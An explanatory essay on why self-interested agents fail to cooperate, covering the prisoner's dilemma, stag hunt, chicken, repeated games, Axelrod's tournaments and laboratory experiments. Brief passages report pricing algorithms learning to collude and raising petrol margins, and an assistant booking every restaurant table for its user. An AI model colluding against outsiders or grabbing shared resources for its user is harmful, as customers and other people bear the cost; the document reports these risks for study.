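# Why self-interested agents fail to cooperate when cooperation would benefit them all

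## What is a mixed-motive situation, and when has cooperation failed?

Self-interested agents often fail to cooperate even when cooperation would benefit them all. Fishing fleets exhaust the stock they all depend on. States fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. The agents may be people, firms, governments or computer programs. Each makes its own choice, but the result also depends on what the others choose. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies such choices. Economists, political scientists and biologists have used it for decades to study why agents can get stuck in a result that none of them likes. AI researchers have joined them now that programs trade, negotiate and plan on people's behalf.

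A game here is a simplified model of a situation. CORE Econ's economics textbook chapter *Social interactions and economic outcomes* lists the parts of a game as the players, the actions each can take, what each knows when choosing, and the payoffs. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is by an agent's own standards.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the most famous game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker then gave it its name with a story about two prisoners who can each get a shorter sentence by testifying against the other. The observation that choices which are best for each individual can be bad for everyone is probably older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* cites the game theorist Howard Raiffa, who thought economists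 had known this long before 1950.

Two farmers make the logic easier to follow than two prisoners. In CORE Econ's version, Anil and Bala have adjacent fields and a problem with pests. Each can spray a cheap insecticide, which also kills the useful insects next door and seeps into the water they both use, or can bring in insects that eat the pests, which costs more and harms nobody. Spraying means defecting: taking the action that serves oneself at the other's expense. In the table, Anil's payoff comes first. (CORE Econ's own numbers are all higher by one, which makes no difference to the reasoning.)

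| | Bala cooperates | Bala defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anil cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Anil defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bala cooperates, Anil gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Bala defects, Anil gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gets Anil 1 more whatever Bala does, so game theorists call it a dominant action. Bala faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

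Cooperation fails because the harm from defecting falls on the other farmer. A farmer who switches from cooperating to defecting gains 1 and takes 2 away from the neighbour, who drops from 2 to 0 if cooperating or from 3 to 1 if defecting. When both switch, each gains 1 from their own choice and loses 2 from the other's, so each ends up 1 worse off than if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If Anil alone goes back to cooperating, Anil's payoff falls from 1 to 0. The other three outcomes are not equilibria, because either farmer can move from 2 to 3 by defecting when both cooperate, and a farmer who cooperates alone can move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Yet mutual defection is also the only outcome that the farmers could leave together with both better off. Going from 1 and 1 to 2 and 2 would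 be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

Self-interest doesn't always lead to this outcome. In another CORE Econ example, the same two farmers choose between growing rice and cassava. Anil's land suits cassava, Bala's suits rice, and the price of a crop falls if both sell it. Each farmer again has a dominant action, and when both take it, each gets 4, the highest payoff in the table. The farmers' motives are the same in both examples, and only the payoffs differ.

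With more than two players, the same structure becomes a social dilemma. Dawes (1980), in *Social Dilemmas*, defined this by two properties: each individual gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the others do, and all get a higher payoff if all cooperate than if all defect. One of Dawes's examples came from Eugene, Oregon, where the authorities asked residents to leave their cars at home during pollution alerts. One car makes no noticeable difference to the air, and a resident who cycles still breathes the drivers' exhaust, so each resident is better off driving. But everyone is worse off if they all drive than if they all cycle.

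### What "self-interested" means

The players need not be selfish in the everyday sense. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain in *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* (2008) that a self-interested agent need not want to harm others or even care only about itself. According to Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham in *Self-Interested Agents and Utility Theory*, the agent only needs to have its own view of which states of the world it likes and act on that view. Two charities, one fighting malaria and the other blindness, can be in a prisoner's dilemma when they court the same donors, because each may spend heavily on advertising that mostly cancels out the other's.

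CORE Econ uses the word more narrowly, for people who ignore how their actions affect anyone else, and contrasts them with people who have "social preferences". This narrower usage is common in economics and causes some confusion, because the payoffs an outsider can measure are often not the ones that motivate people. Dawes remarks that few of us would take $500 for ourselves and nothing for a friend if we could each have $498 instead. People vote and give to public television knowing that their own contribution changes almost nothing. A table of payoffs in dollars or years of prison may have the form of a social dilemma even though the people it describes face no dilemma, because they also value the friend's share or a clear conscience.

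If payoffs measure how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards, they already include all such concerns. The 2 and the 3 then reflect whatever Anil feels for Bala, and defecting still gives him the higher payoff, so an appeal to the farmers' better nature adds no further reason to cooperate.

### Three more games

Not every failure has a dominant action behind it. In the stag hunt, a story that goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a research agenda written mostly at the AI company DeepMind, give it these payoffs:

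| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

Neither hunter is tempted to exploit the other, because if one hunts stag, the other does best by joining in. Hunting stag together is therefore an equilibrium, but so is hunting hare, since a hunter who expects the other to go after a hare should do the same. Each hunter's best choice depends on how likely the other is to hunt stag. Hunting stag with a partner who turns up with probability *p* yields *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* exceeds about 55 per cent. A hunter who puts the odds at fifty-fifty should therefore hunt hare, and two such hunters will both go without the stag they wanted. Talking can help a good deal because, as Dafoe and colleagues point out, a hunter who says "stag" and is believed has every reason to follow through.

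In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Dafoe and colleagues' numbers are these:

| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| **Drive straight** | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best reply is to do the opposite of what the other does. There are two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. Talk helps much less than in the stag hunt, because when one driver announces that they will go straight, the other can pretend not to hear or believe it. A driver who could make it impossible to swerve would force the other to give way, but if both do this, they crash. In a third equilibrium, each driver swerves at random half the time. Neither can do better by changing the odds, and they crash in one meeting out of four.

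In the last game, two parties divide a surplus. They can produce something worth 4 if they strike a deal, and each claims 1, 2 or 3. If the claims add up to 4 or less, each party gets what it claimed. Otherwise, there is no deal and both get nothing.

| | Other claims 1 | Other claims 2 | Other claims 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Claim 2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Claim 3** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

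The three pairs of claims that add up to exactly 4 are all equilibria, and none wastes any of the surplus. The parties agree that a deal is better than no deal but disagree about which deal to make. If one holds out for 3 while the other insists on 2, both get nothing. An even split looks obvious in a symmetric table like this one, but less so when one side has put in more of the work or has better alternatives elsewhere. Each side can then sincerely believe that its own claim is the fair one.

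### Between partners and opponents

The four games have different obstacles, but all are mixed-motive situations, meaning that the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. The economist Thomas Schelling, who named the category, noted in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that English has "partners" for people whose interests coincide and "opponents" for people whose interests clash, but no good word for the relation between parties to a strike, a negotiation or a war, who are both at once.

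Schelling also distinguished these cases by plotting each possible outcome as a point, with one player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. In a game of pure conflict, all the points lie on a downward-sloping line, so whatever is better for one player is worse for the other. In a game of pure common interest, they lie on an upward-sloping line. A mixed game has at least one pair of points that slopes upward and one that slopes downward. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies easily, because moving from (1, 1) to (2, 2) helps both players, while moving from (0, 3) to (3, 0) helps one and hurts the other. The stag hunt qualifies more narrowly. Both hunters rank catching the stag first, but if only one of them hunts it, each would rather be the other hunter, who gets a hare.

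Most dealings lie somewhere in this middle ground. *Multiagent Framework*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of two neighbouring shops that compete for customers but both want a clean and inviting street. Schelling thought that even wars are rarely pure conflict, except for wars of extermination, because both sides usually want to avoid some damage. "Winning" then means gaining by one's own values, which isn't the same as gaining more than the adversary, and a union can win a strike that never takes place. Schelling thought this idea was elementary and was surprised to learn that it had been new to John Strachey, a former British defence minister, who had known that conflict and common interest could exist side by side but had thought they were separable.

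Dafoe and colleagues support the same point with a count. If two players have two actions each, and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 distinct games, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Pure conflict is rarer still with a third player, since two of the three can usually gain by joining forces against the other. This counts possible games, not real situations, and Dafoe and colleagues believe, but do not demonstrate, that pure conflict is also rare in life. Yet the famous early successes of game-playing AI, in chess, go and two-player poker, were all in games of pure conflict. In a rough keyword analysis, Dafoe and colleagues found that machine-learning papers directed about 10 to 15 per cent of their citations of multi-agent research to work on pure conflict, against 2 per cent for economics papers. Players in such games have no shared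 interests, so programs trained on them get no practice in cooperating.

### What counts as a failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, uses "conflict" to mean any outcome of a mixed-motive situation that is not on the Pareto frontier. An outcome is off the frontier if a Pareto improvement on it is attainable. This includes lawsuits and wars, but also overfishing and countries undercutting one another's regulations, which can happen without any hostility. "Cooperation failure" is a plainer name for the same thing.

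In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection fits this description. When one farmer sprays and the other doesn't, the result of 3 and 0 may be outrageous, but it lies on the frontier because no other cell makes the loser better off without making the winner worse off. In chicken, only the crash is a failure. In the division game, claims that are too modest fail, as do claims that are too greedy. If one party asks for 1 and the other for 2, they waste a unit that either could have had without reducing the other's share.

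The definition therefore does not address fairness, which some will think a serious gap. But it can be applied without weighing one person's gain against another's loss. Dawes made the same choice in defining social dilemmas, because it is hard to compare a driver's convenience with the health of a cyclist's lungs. It is much easier to establish that each of them would prefer clean air.

An outcome is "attainable" here if the agents could bring it about through the actions open to them, whether or not they have an incentive to take those actions. If "attainable" also required that incentive, mutual cooperation in the one-off prisoner's dilemma would not be attainable, and so mutual defection would not count as a failure of cooperation.

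Agents can also miss a good outcome when their goals are identical. Hammond and colleagues call this miscoordination and treat it separately. Two athletes who both want the same gold medal don't have identical goals in this sense, because only one can win it, but teammates who can only win or lose together do. Drivers have nearly the same goal in avoiding collisions, but they can still crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. To show this with AI systems, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

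When agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce a plan and the rest can follow, since nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems become more capable. They see no such guarantee when motives are mixed, because greater skill may make each agent better at pursuing its own side of the conflict.

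For the same reason, Dafoe and colleagues distinguish cooperative AI, the field they set out to define, from the problem of making AI systems do what their users intend. Cooperative AI research aims to help people and machines improve their joint welfare, and it takes their basic preferences as given. Getting a machine to serve its user is a "vertical" problem, with one party clearly in charge, while cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems between several parties whose wishes all count. Solving the vertical problem doesn't solve the horizontal ones. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The assistant does what its user would like, but if every assistant did the same, reservations would soon be worth very little.

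### Better for whom?

"Better for all" covers only the players in the game. Suppose that Anil and Bala own the only two petrol stations in a town, and that cooperating means keeping prices high while defecting means undercutting the other. The table is the same as before, so both would gain by cooperating, but it leaves out their customers. If the customers are included as a third player, moving from low prices to high ones is no longer a Pareto improvement. Competition in such a market is a cooperation failure among the sellers, and competition law exists largely to stop them from cooperating in this way.

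Hammond and colleagues call unwanted cooperation of this kind collusion and list it as a danger in its own right, noting that pricing programs may learn to collude even if no developer intended it. They report that German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competitors. Dafoe and colleagues give further examples of harmful cooperation, such as students who share answers in an exam and criminals who rely on reputation systems to trade with one another. They nonetheless hypothesise that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate do more good than harm overall, partly because cooperation benefits those who take part directly, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. That may be right on average, but judging a particular case still requires looking at who is left out of the cooperation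 and how it affects them.

### Why not simply agree?

CORE Econ attributes the farmers' insecticide problem to three features of their situation: neither cares about the other's payoff, nobody can make a farmer who sprays pay for the damage, and the two cannot reach an agreement beforehand. Letting them make an agreement would not solve the problem, because it would leave the payoffs unchanged. They would easily agree on 2 each, but a farmer who expects the other to keep the promise would still get 3 instead of 2 by breaking it, and one who expects the other to break it would get 1 instead of 0 by breaking it too.

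Parties can fail to agree on a better outcome, or to carry it out, even when all of them can see it. Sometimes the cause is strategic uncertainty, where each party would cooperate if the others did but doubts that they will. Sometimes it is a commitment problem, where a deal fails because some party would later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself not to. One party may have private information about its costs or strength and good reason to misstate it, which is how some political scientists explain wars that both sides would have done better to settle. The parties may all want a deal but lose it by fighting over how to divide the gains. In a large group, each member may leave the work to the rest.

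## Why does repeated interaction not guarantee cooperation?

If Anil and Bala choose only once, both spray. But neighbours farm side by side year after year, and a farmer who sprays this season may lose out next season when the neighbour sprays in return. Repetition can therefore make cooperation worthwhile even for agents who care only about their own payoffs. It often fails to produce cooperation, mainly because mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when a long future makes mutual cooperation one too.

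### How repetition makes cooperation possible

Suppose that after each season there is a chance δ, the continuation probability, that the farmers face the same choice again. If δ is 0.9, they play ten rounds on average. Suppose also that Bala plays grim trigger, which means cooperating until either farmer defects and then defecting for ever. If Anil always cooperates, he gets 2 in every round that takes place, so his expected total is

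2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If he defects at once, he gets 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ).

The first total is at least as large as the second if δ is at least 1/2. Defecting gives Anil 1 more now and 1 less in every later round, and the expected number of later rounds, δ/(1 − δ), reaches 1 when δ is 1/2. Delaying the defection doesn't help him, since he faces the same trade-off in every round. Bala's threat is credible because once both farmers are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone.

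This is a special case of the folk theorem. If the players can together produce a pair of average payoffs that gives each more than it could secure alone, some equilibrium yields that pair when δ is high enough. Each farmer can secure 1 alone, so cooperating every season meets the condition. So does an arrangement in which Anil sprays every third season and Bala never does, which gives them averages of about 2.33 and 1.33. Bala will accept this if the alternative is permanent defection. A long future thus also gives the farmers more to disagree about, which can make bargaining harder.

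The economist Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches", a remark quoted in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments. A theory that allows almost any outcome is little help in predicting which one will occur.

### Why permanent defection survives

If Bala will always defect, whatever Anil does, then Anil gets 0 instead of 1 each time he cooperates, and cooperating doesn't change what Bala does later. So at every value of δ, even 0.99, it is an equilibrium for both farmers to always defect.

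Anil's best choice depends on what he expects of Bala. Say that he thinks Bala plays grim trigger with probability *p* and permanent defection otherwise, and that he is choosing between the same two strategies. If Bala plays grim trigger, Anil does better by playing it too, and the difference between the two totals above is (2δ − 1)/(1 − δ). If Bala always defects, Anil loses 1 in the first round by cooperating and nothing after that, since he then defects as well. Grim trigger is the better choice if *p*(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ) is at least 1 − *p*, which simplifies to

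*p* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

When δ is 1/2, the lowest value at which cooperation can be an equilibrium, Anil has to be certain that Bala will play grim trigger. When δ is 2/3, he needs to think the probability is at least 1/2, and above that value of δ cooperation is risk-dominant. When δ is 0.9, a probability of 1/9 is enough. A longer future reduces the trust that cooperation requires but never eliminates the need for it.

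### Experiments with human partners

In a typical experiment, two people play the prisoner's dilemma for money on computers. After each round, the match continues with probability δ, which both players know. When it ends, they move on to new partners. In the first such studies, in the 1970s and 1980s, people played a single match under each set of conditions, and δ made only a modest difference to cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 later papers in which people played many matches, covering 32 combinations of δ and payoffs, 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. The table gives the first-round cooperation rates from a statistical model they fitted to these data.

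| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First match** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh match** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth match** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

In their first match, people hardly respond to an increase in δ. By the fifteenth, the same increase raises cooperation by 61 percentage points. With experience, people learn to cooperate when a match is likely to last and to defect when it is likely to end soon.

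These rates are for a game with milder payoffs than the farmers'. The temptation to defect and the loss from cooperating alone are both half as large relative to the gain from mutual cooperation. In this game, cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/3. At δ = 0.5, a player needs to be 50 per cent sure that the partner plays grim trigger, and about half of experienced players cooperate. At δ = 0.895, 6 per cent is enough, and about four in five cooperate.

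Two of the experiments show that this required confidence matters even when δ stays the same. Both set δ at 0.875, well above the minimum for a cooperative equilibrium. In one, a player lost little by cooperating with a defector, so the required confidence was only about 5 per cent, and 86 per cent of players cooperated in the first round of the seventh match. In the other, the loss was about ten times as large, which raised the required confidence to 35 per cent, and only about a third cooperated. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that the existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't mean that most people will cooperate. Cooperation becomes common only if it is worthwhile even for players who seriously doubt their partners.

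Whether players cooperate also depends partly on chance. A player whose last partner began by cooperating is 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next match, even though the new partner is probably someone else. If the previous match lasted 15 rounds instead of 5, the likelihood rises by another 6 points. So if people's initial beliefs are close to the dividing line, a few early encounters can lead similar groups to very different habits.

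Most people use simple strategies. Permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most play in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report estimates. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, which punishes a defection but restores cooperation once the partner cooperates again.

Kindness seems to explain little of this cooperation. Where cooperation can be an equilibrium, people who give more money away in other experiments do not cooperate more, and most players in one study said they wanted to earn the most points in the long run. Many of those who defect in favourable conditions may simply expect less cooperation from their partners, and they are not necessarily greedier than people who cooperate.

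### Replacing the partner with a robot

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had 100 students play against a computer program to separate doubts about the partner from other causes of defection. The students knew that the program played grim trigger, and the screen reminded them before each choice what the program would do. As in the farmers' game, cooperating throughout is best if δ is above 1/2, and defecting throughout is best if it is below.

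First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues judged this response much stronger than the one estimated for human pairs. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed in more than the partner, but it fits the idea that uncertainty about others weakens people's response to the future. Playing against a robot removes that uncertainty. It also removes the second equilibrium, since permanent defection is no longer a best reply when δ is high, and it makes altruism an unlikely motive. The player can then work out alone whether a gain now is worth the later losses.

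Only two of the 100 students made the best choice every time. About a quarter defected in the first round at δ = 0.7, where cooperating was best. Overall, students cooperated in 48 per cent of first rounds, although cooperating was the best choice in only a third. Just over half returned to cooperating at least once after defecting, which could not benefit them against a grim-trigger program. Others cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently trying to guess which round would be the last. Perfect knowledge of the partner would therefore remove some, but not all, failures of cooperation between people.

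### When everyone knows the last round

So far, the players have never known which round would be their last. Now suppose Anil and Bala know that they will both sell their land after ten seasons. In the tenth season there is no future cooperation to protect, so both spray. Nothing they do in the ninth can change that, so both spray then too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier season, so both spray in every season, whether there are ten or a thousand.

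Yet people do cooperate in experiments with a known end, at least for a time, and they earn more by doing so. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a little doubt about the other player can make this rational. Suppose Bala thinks there is a small chance that Anil can only play tit-for-tat. Even if Anil can play other strategies, he has reason to act as if he can't. The first time he sprays unprovoked, Bala learns that he isn't limited to tit-for-tat, and from then on backward induction applies and both spray. While many seasons remain, Anil would lose more from this than he would gain by spraying first. Bala can expect Anil to return cooperation either way, and so cooperates too.

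Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt but not on the length of the game. With the farmers' payoffs and a one-in-ten chance that Anil can only play tit-for-tat, their formula rules out defection while more than 83 rounds remain, in any equilibrium that is not Pareto-inferior to another. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the farmers would therefore cooperate for at least the first 917. The formula does not guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round game, but Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose and that cooperation may last much longer than the limits imply.

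The kind of doubt also matters. If each farmer thinks the other might simply enjoy mutual cooperation, cooperation becomes possible but not assured, because each must still expect the other to cooperate. Doubt about the end date can have a similar effect. The number of rounds is common knowledge if both players know it, know that the other knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if the number falls even slightly short of being common knowledge.

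Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. But experiments disagreed about whether people learn to defect earlier as they gain experience, as backward induction would suggest. To find out why, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed data from five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran one of their own, reported in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). In their own experiment, subjects played up to 30 matches of either four or eight rounds, with payoffs that made cooperation either easier or harder.

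In experiments with a fixed number of rounds, two kinds of learning pull average cooperation in opposite directions. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they settle on a threshold strategy: they cooperate as long as their partner does, until a planned round, and defect from then on. This reduces early defections and makes people look more cooperative. But someone who expects their partner to defect in round seven does best to defect in round six, so players gradually plan to defect earlier. In the eight-round game with payoffs that made cooperation easier, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 per cent, while the most common point of breakdown came about one round earlier for every ten matches played.

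Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it, while the loss from trusting the wrong partner stays the same. Another popular explanation is that people can't reason back through many steps. Embrey and colleagues tested this by comparing the eight-round game with the harder payoffs to the four-round game with the easier ones. In both, a player needed to be about 40 per cent sure that the partner would cooperate conditionally for cooperation to be worthwhile. If the number of steps mattered in itself, the longer game should have produced more first-round cooperation, but the rates were similar, mostly between 40 and 60 per cent.

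Thirty matches were too few to show where this process ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated up to 1,000 matches. Cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent in three of the four conditions. In the most favourable one, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent even after long experience, though it was still slowly falling. Removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulations had only a limited effect on the speed of the decline. This suggests that such people, who are central to the account of Kreps and colleagues, are not the main reason cooperation unravels so slowly.

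### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat became famous through two tournaments between computer programs, held by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, for which 14 researchers submitted programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points a match, against 500 for the runner-up. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would have scored 600 each. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second tournament, whose 62 entrants had seen the first results and did not know how long the matches would be. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to never defecting first, retaliating at once, forgiving at once and being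 easy for others to understand.

Later researchers found that tit-for-tat's victory depended on the rules and on which programs entered. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) took the scores from the first tournament and imagined a preliminary round in three groups, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won in 11 per cent of the 756,756 possible groupings, while another program won in 30 per cent. They also point out that a tit-for-tat player can never outscore its partner in a match, so it comes last when ranked by matches won. This objection is weaker than the first, because doing well in a mixed-motive situation doesn't require outscoring the other player.

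*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 reruns of the tournament using its surviving code, which the team got working again. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns. A program by Otto Borufsen, which works much like tit-for-tat but can also break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31 per cent. Both benefited from the mix of opponents, since the programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time on average and many of their creators had designed them to work well with tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the strategies above it came from machine training rather than human design, and did well partly by exploiting weaker strategies.

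Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, made a related criticism of Axelrod's evolutionary simulation, in which successful strategies spread at the expense of others. Cooperation did well there because Axelrod had restricted which strategies could take part. In Nachbar's own simulations, which kept the incentives of a game with a fixed end, defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, though it could flourish to some extent for long periods first. The tournaments show that reciprocity can do very well among players willing to reciprocate, but they don't identify a strategy that is best against everyone. No such strategy exists, since grim trigger is a good reply to a grim-trigger player but a poor one to a permanent defector.

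### Mistakes and unclear signals

Axelrod's programs always played the move their rules selected and always received an accurate record of the other program's moves. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of moves at random, average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent, and tit-for-tat dropped below Borufsen's program, which came tenth.

Mistakes can disrupt cooperation even when players interact repeatedly. In the farmers' game, suppose that Anil and Bala both play tit-for-tat and that Anil sprays once by accident. Next season Bala sprays in return, while Anil copies Bala's earlier cooperation. The season after, Anil retaliates and Bala cooperates. They take turns getting 3 and 0, so each averages 1.5 instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating. Another mistake may restore cooperation, or it may leave both spraying every season. If the relationship goes on long enough, they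 will spend equal time in each of the four cells of the payoff table and average 1.5, as if each had chosen by tossing a coin. Rarer mistakes only delay this. Grim trigger does worse, because a single mistake ends cooperation for good.

A more forgiving player can break the cycle by overlooking some defections. Suppose Bala ignores each one with probability *q*. Anil may then start to spray on purpose. If he does so once, he gains 1 now and, if Bala retaliates, loses 2 in the next season, so he doesn't gain overall as long as 2δ(1 − *q*) is at least 1. Bala can therefore safely overlook up to 44 per cent of defections when δ is 0.9 and up to 25 per cent when δ is 2/3, but none when δ is 1/2.

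People become more tolerant of defection when mistakes are possible. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and both players saw only the result. With these errors, 74 per cent of players started by cooperating and then either waited for a second or third defection before punishing or returned to cooperation after punishing. Without errors, 47 per cent did. In several experiments of this kind, many people began by cooperating despite the errors, but in some of the experiments cooperation rarely lasted to the end of the match.

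Cooperation should be even harder when each player gets a separate, unreliable report of what the other did. Anil may punish Bala for a defection that never happened, and Bala won't know why. The few experiments on this have had mixed results. In one with only 16 subjects, the cooperation rate was 68 per cent when players learned afterwards that a bad payoff had been an accident, and 21 per cent when they didn't. In a larger one, 10 per cent of the reports were wrong, yet first-round cooperation among experienced players was 61 per cent, close to the 65 per cent with perfect information. Players with private reports waited about as long before punishing as players who could see each other's reports, but once they started punishing, they were less ready to return to cooperation.

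## Why does distrust prevent cooperation that both sides want?

As the stag hunt showed, cooperation can fail even when neither side is tempted to exploit the other, because each doubts that the other will join in. How much trust they need depends on the payoffs. In this version, a hare is worth almost as much as a share of the stag:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
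| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75 per cent likely to join. Each may know that the other would prefer to hunt stag together and still expect them to hunt hare, because the other may also doubt that their partner will join.

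### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between equilibria such as the two in the stag hunt. Hunting stag is payoff-dominant because it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Hunting hare is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game like this one means that it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to do either. On average, hare then yields 3 and stag only 2. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance, so in their theory rational hunters hunt stag.

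In experiments, people mostly don't cooperate when they would lose out if their partner didn't. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing*, used a game in which the safe action always earned 800 points, while the risky one earned 1,000 if the partner also took it and nothing otherwise. The risky action was therefore the better choice only if a player was more than 80 per cent sure that the partner would take it too. Over ten rounds, each with a new partner, both players took the risky action in only 2 per cent of pairings.

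### Why larger groups need more trust

The problem gets worse when success depends on everyone. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had each member of a group choose a number from 1 to 7, which can be thought of as effort. Each person's pay rose by 20 cents for every step in the group's lowest number and fell by 10 cents for every step in their own. If all chose 7, they earned $1.30 each, and if all chose 1, they earned $0.70. Someone who chose 7 when another member chose 1 earned only $0.10. Nobody gained by choosing a lower number than everyone else, because each step down saved them 10 cents but also reduced the group's lowest number, which lost them 20 cents.

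In groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest number nevertheless fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached 7. The payoffs suggest why. A player choosing between 7 and 1 does better with 7 if there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose 7. That requires 50 per cent confidence in a single partner, but more than 95 per cent confidence in each of 15 others who choose independently. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, likewise attributed the results to strategic uncertainty. He argued that the usual criteria for choosing between equilibria do not explain them, and that a theory of how players adapt does better.

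### When talk helps

Talking often helps players cooperate in the stag hunt. When Clark and colleagues let both players announce their intended actions first, the share of meetings in which both took the risky action rose from 2 to 70 per cent.

Robert Aumann, another game theorist, argued in 1990 that the value of talk depends on whether a player who intends to play safe gains when the other takes a risk. In the table above, someone who intends to hunt hare doesn't care what the other hunter does and so has no reason to lie. In Aumann's own example, two players get 9 each if both take the risky action and 7 each if both play safe. If they choose differently, the safe player gets 8 and the other gets 0. A player who intends to play safe therefore wants the other to take the risk, which raises their own payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann concluded that every player would announce the risky action,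 whatever they intended to do, so the other player learns nothing from the announcement. Harsanyi later cited this argument when he gave up payoff dominance and kept only risk dominance.

The economist Joseph Farrell replied that the order of decisions matters. A player who has already decided to play safe will send a misleading message. But a player who sends the message first, and expects the other to believe it, then does best to keep their word, because that earns 9 rather than 8. Both views are consistent, so choosing between them depends on how people actually behave.

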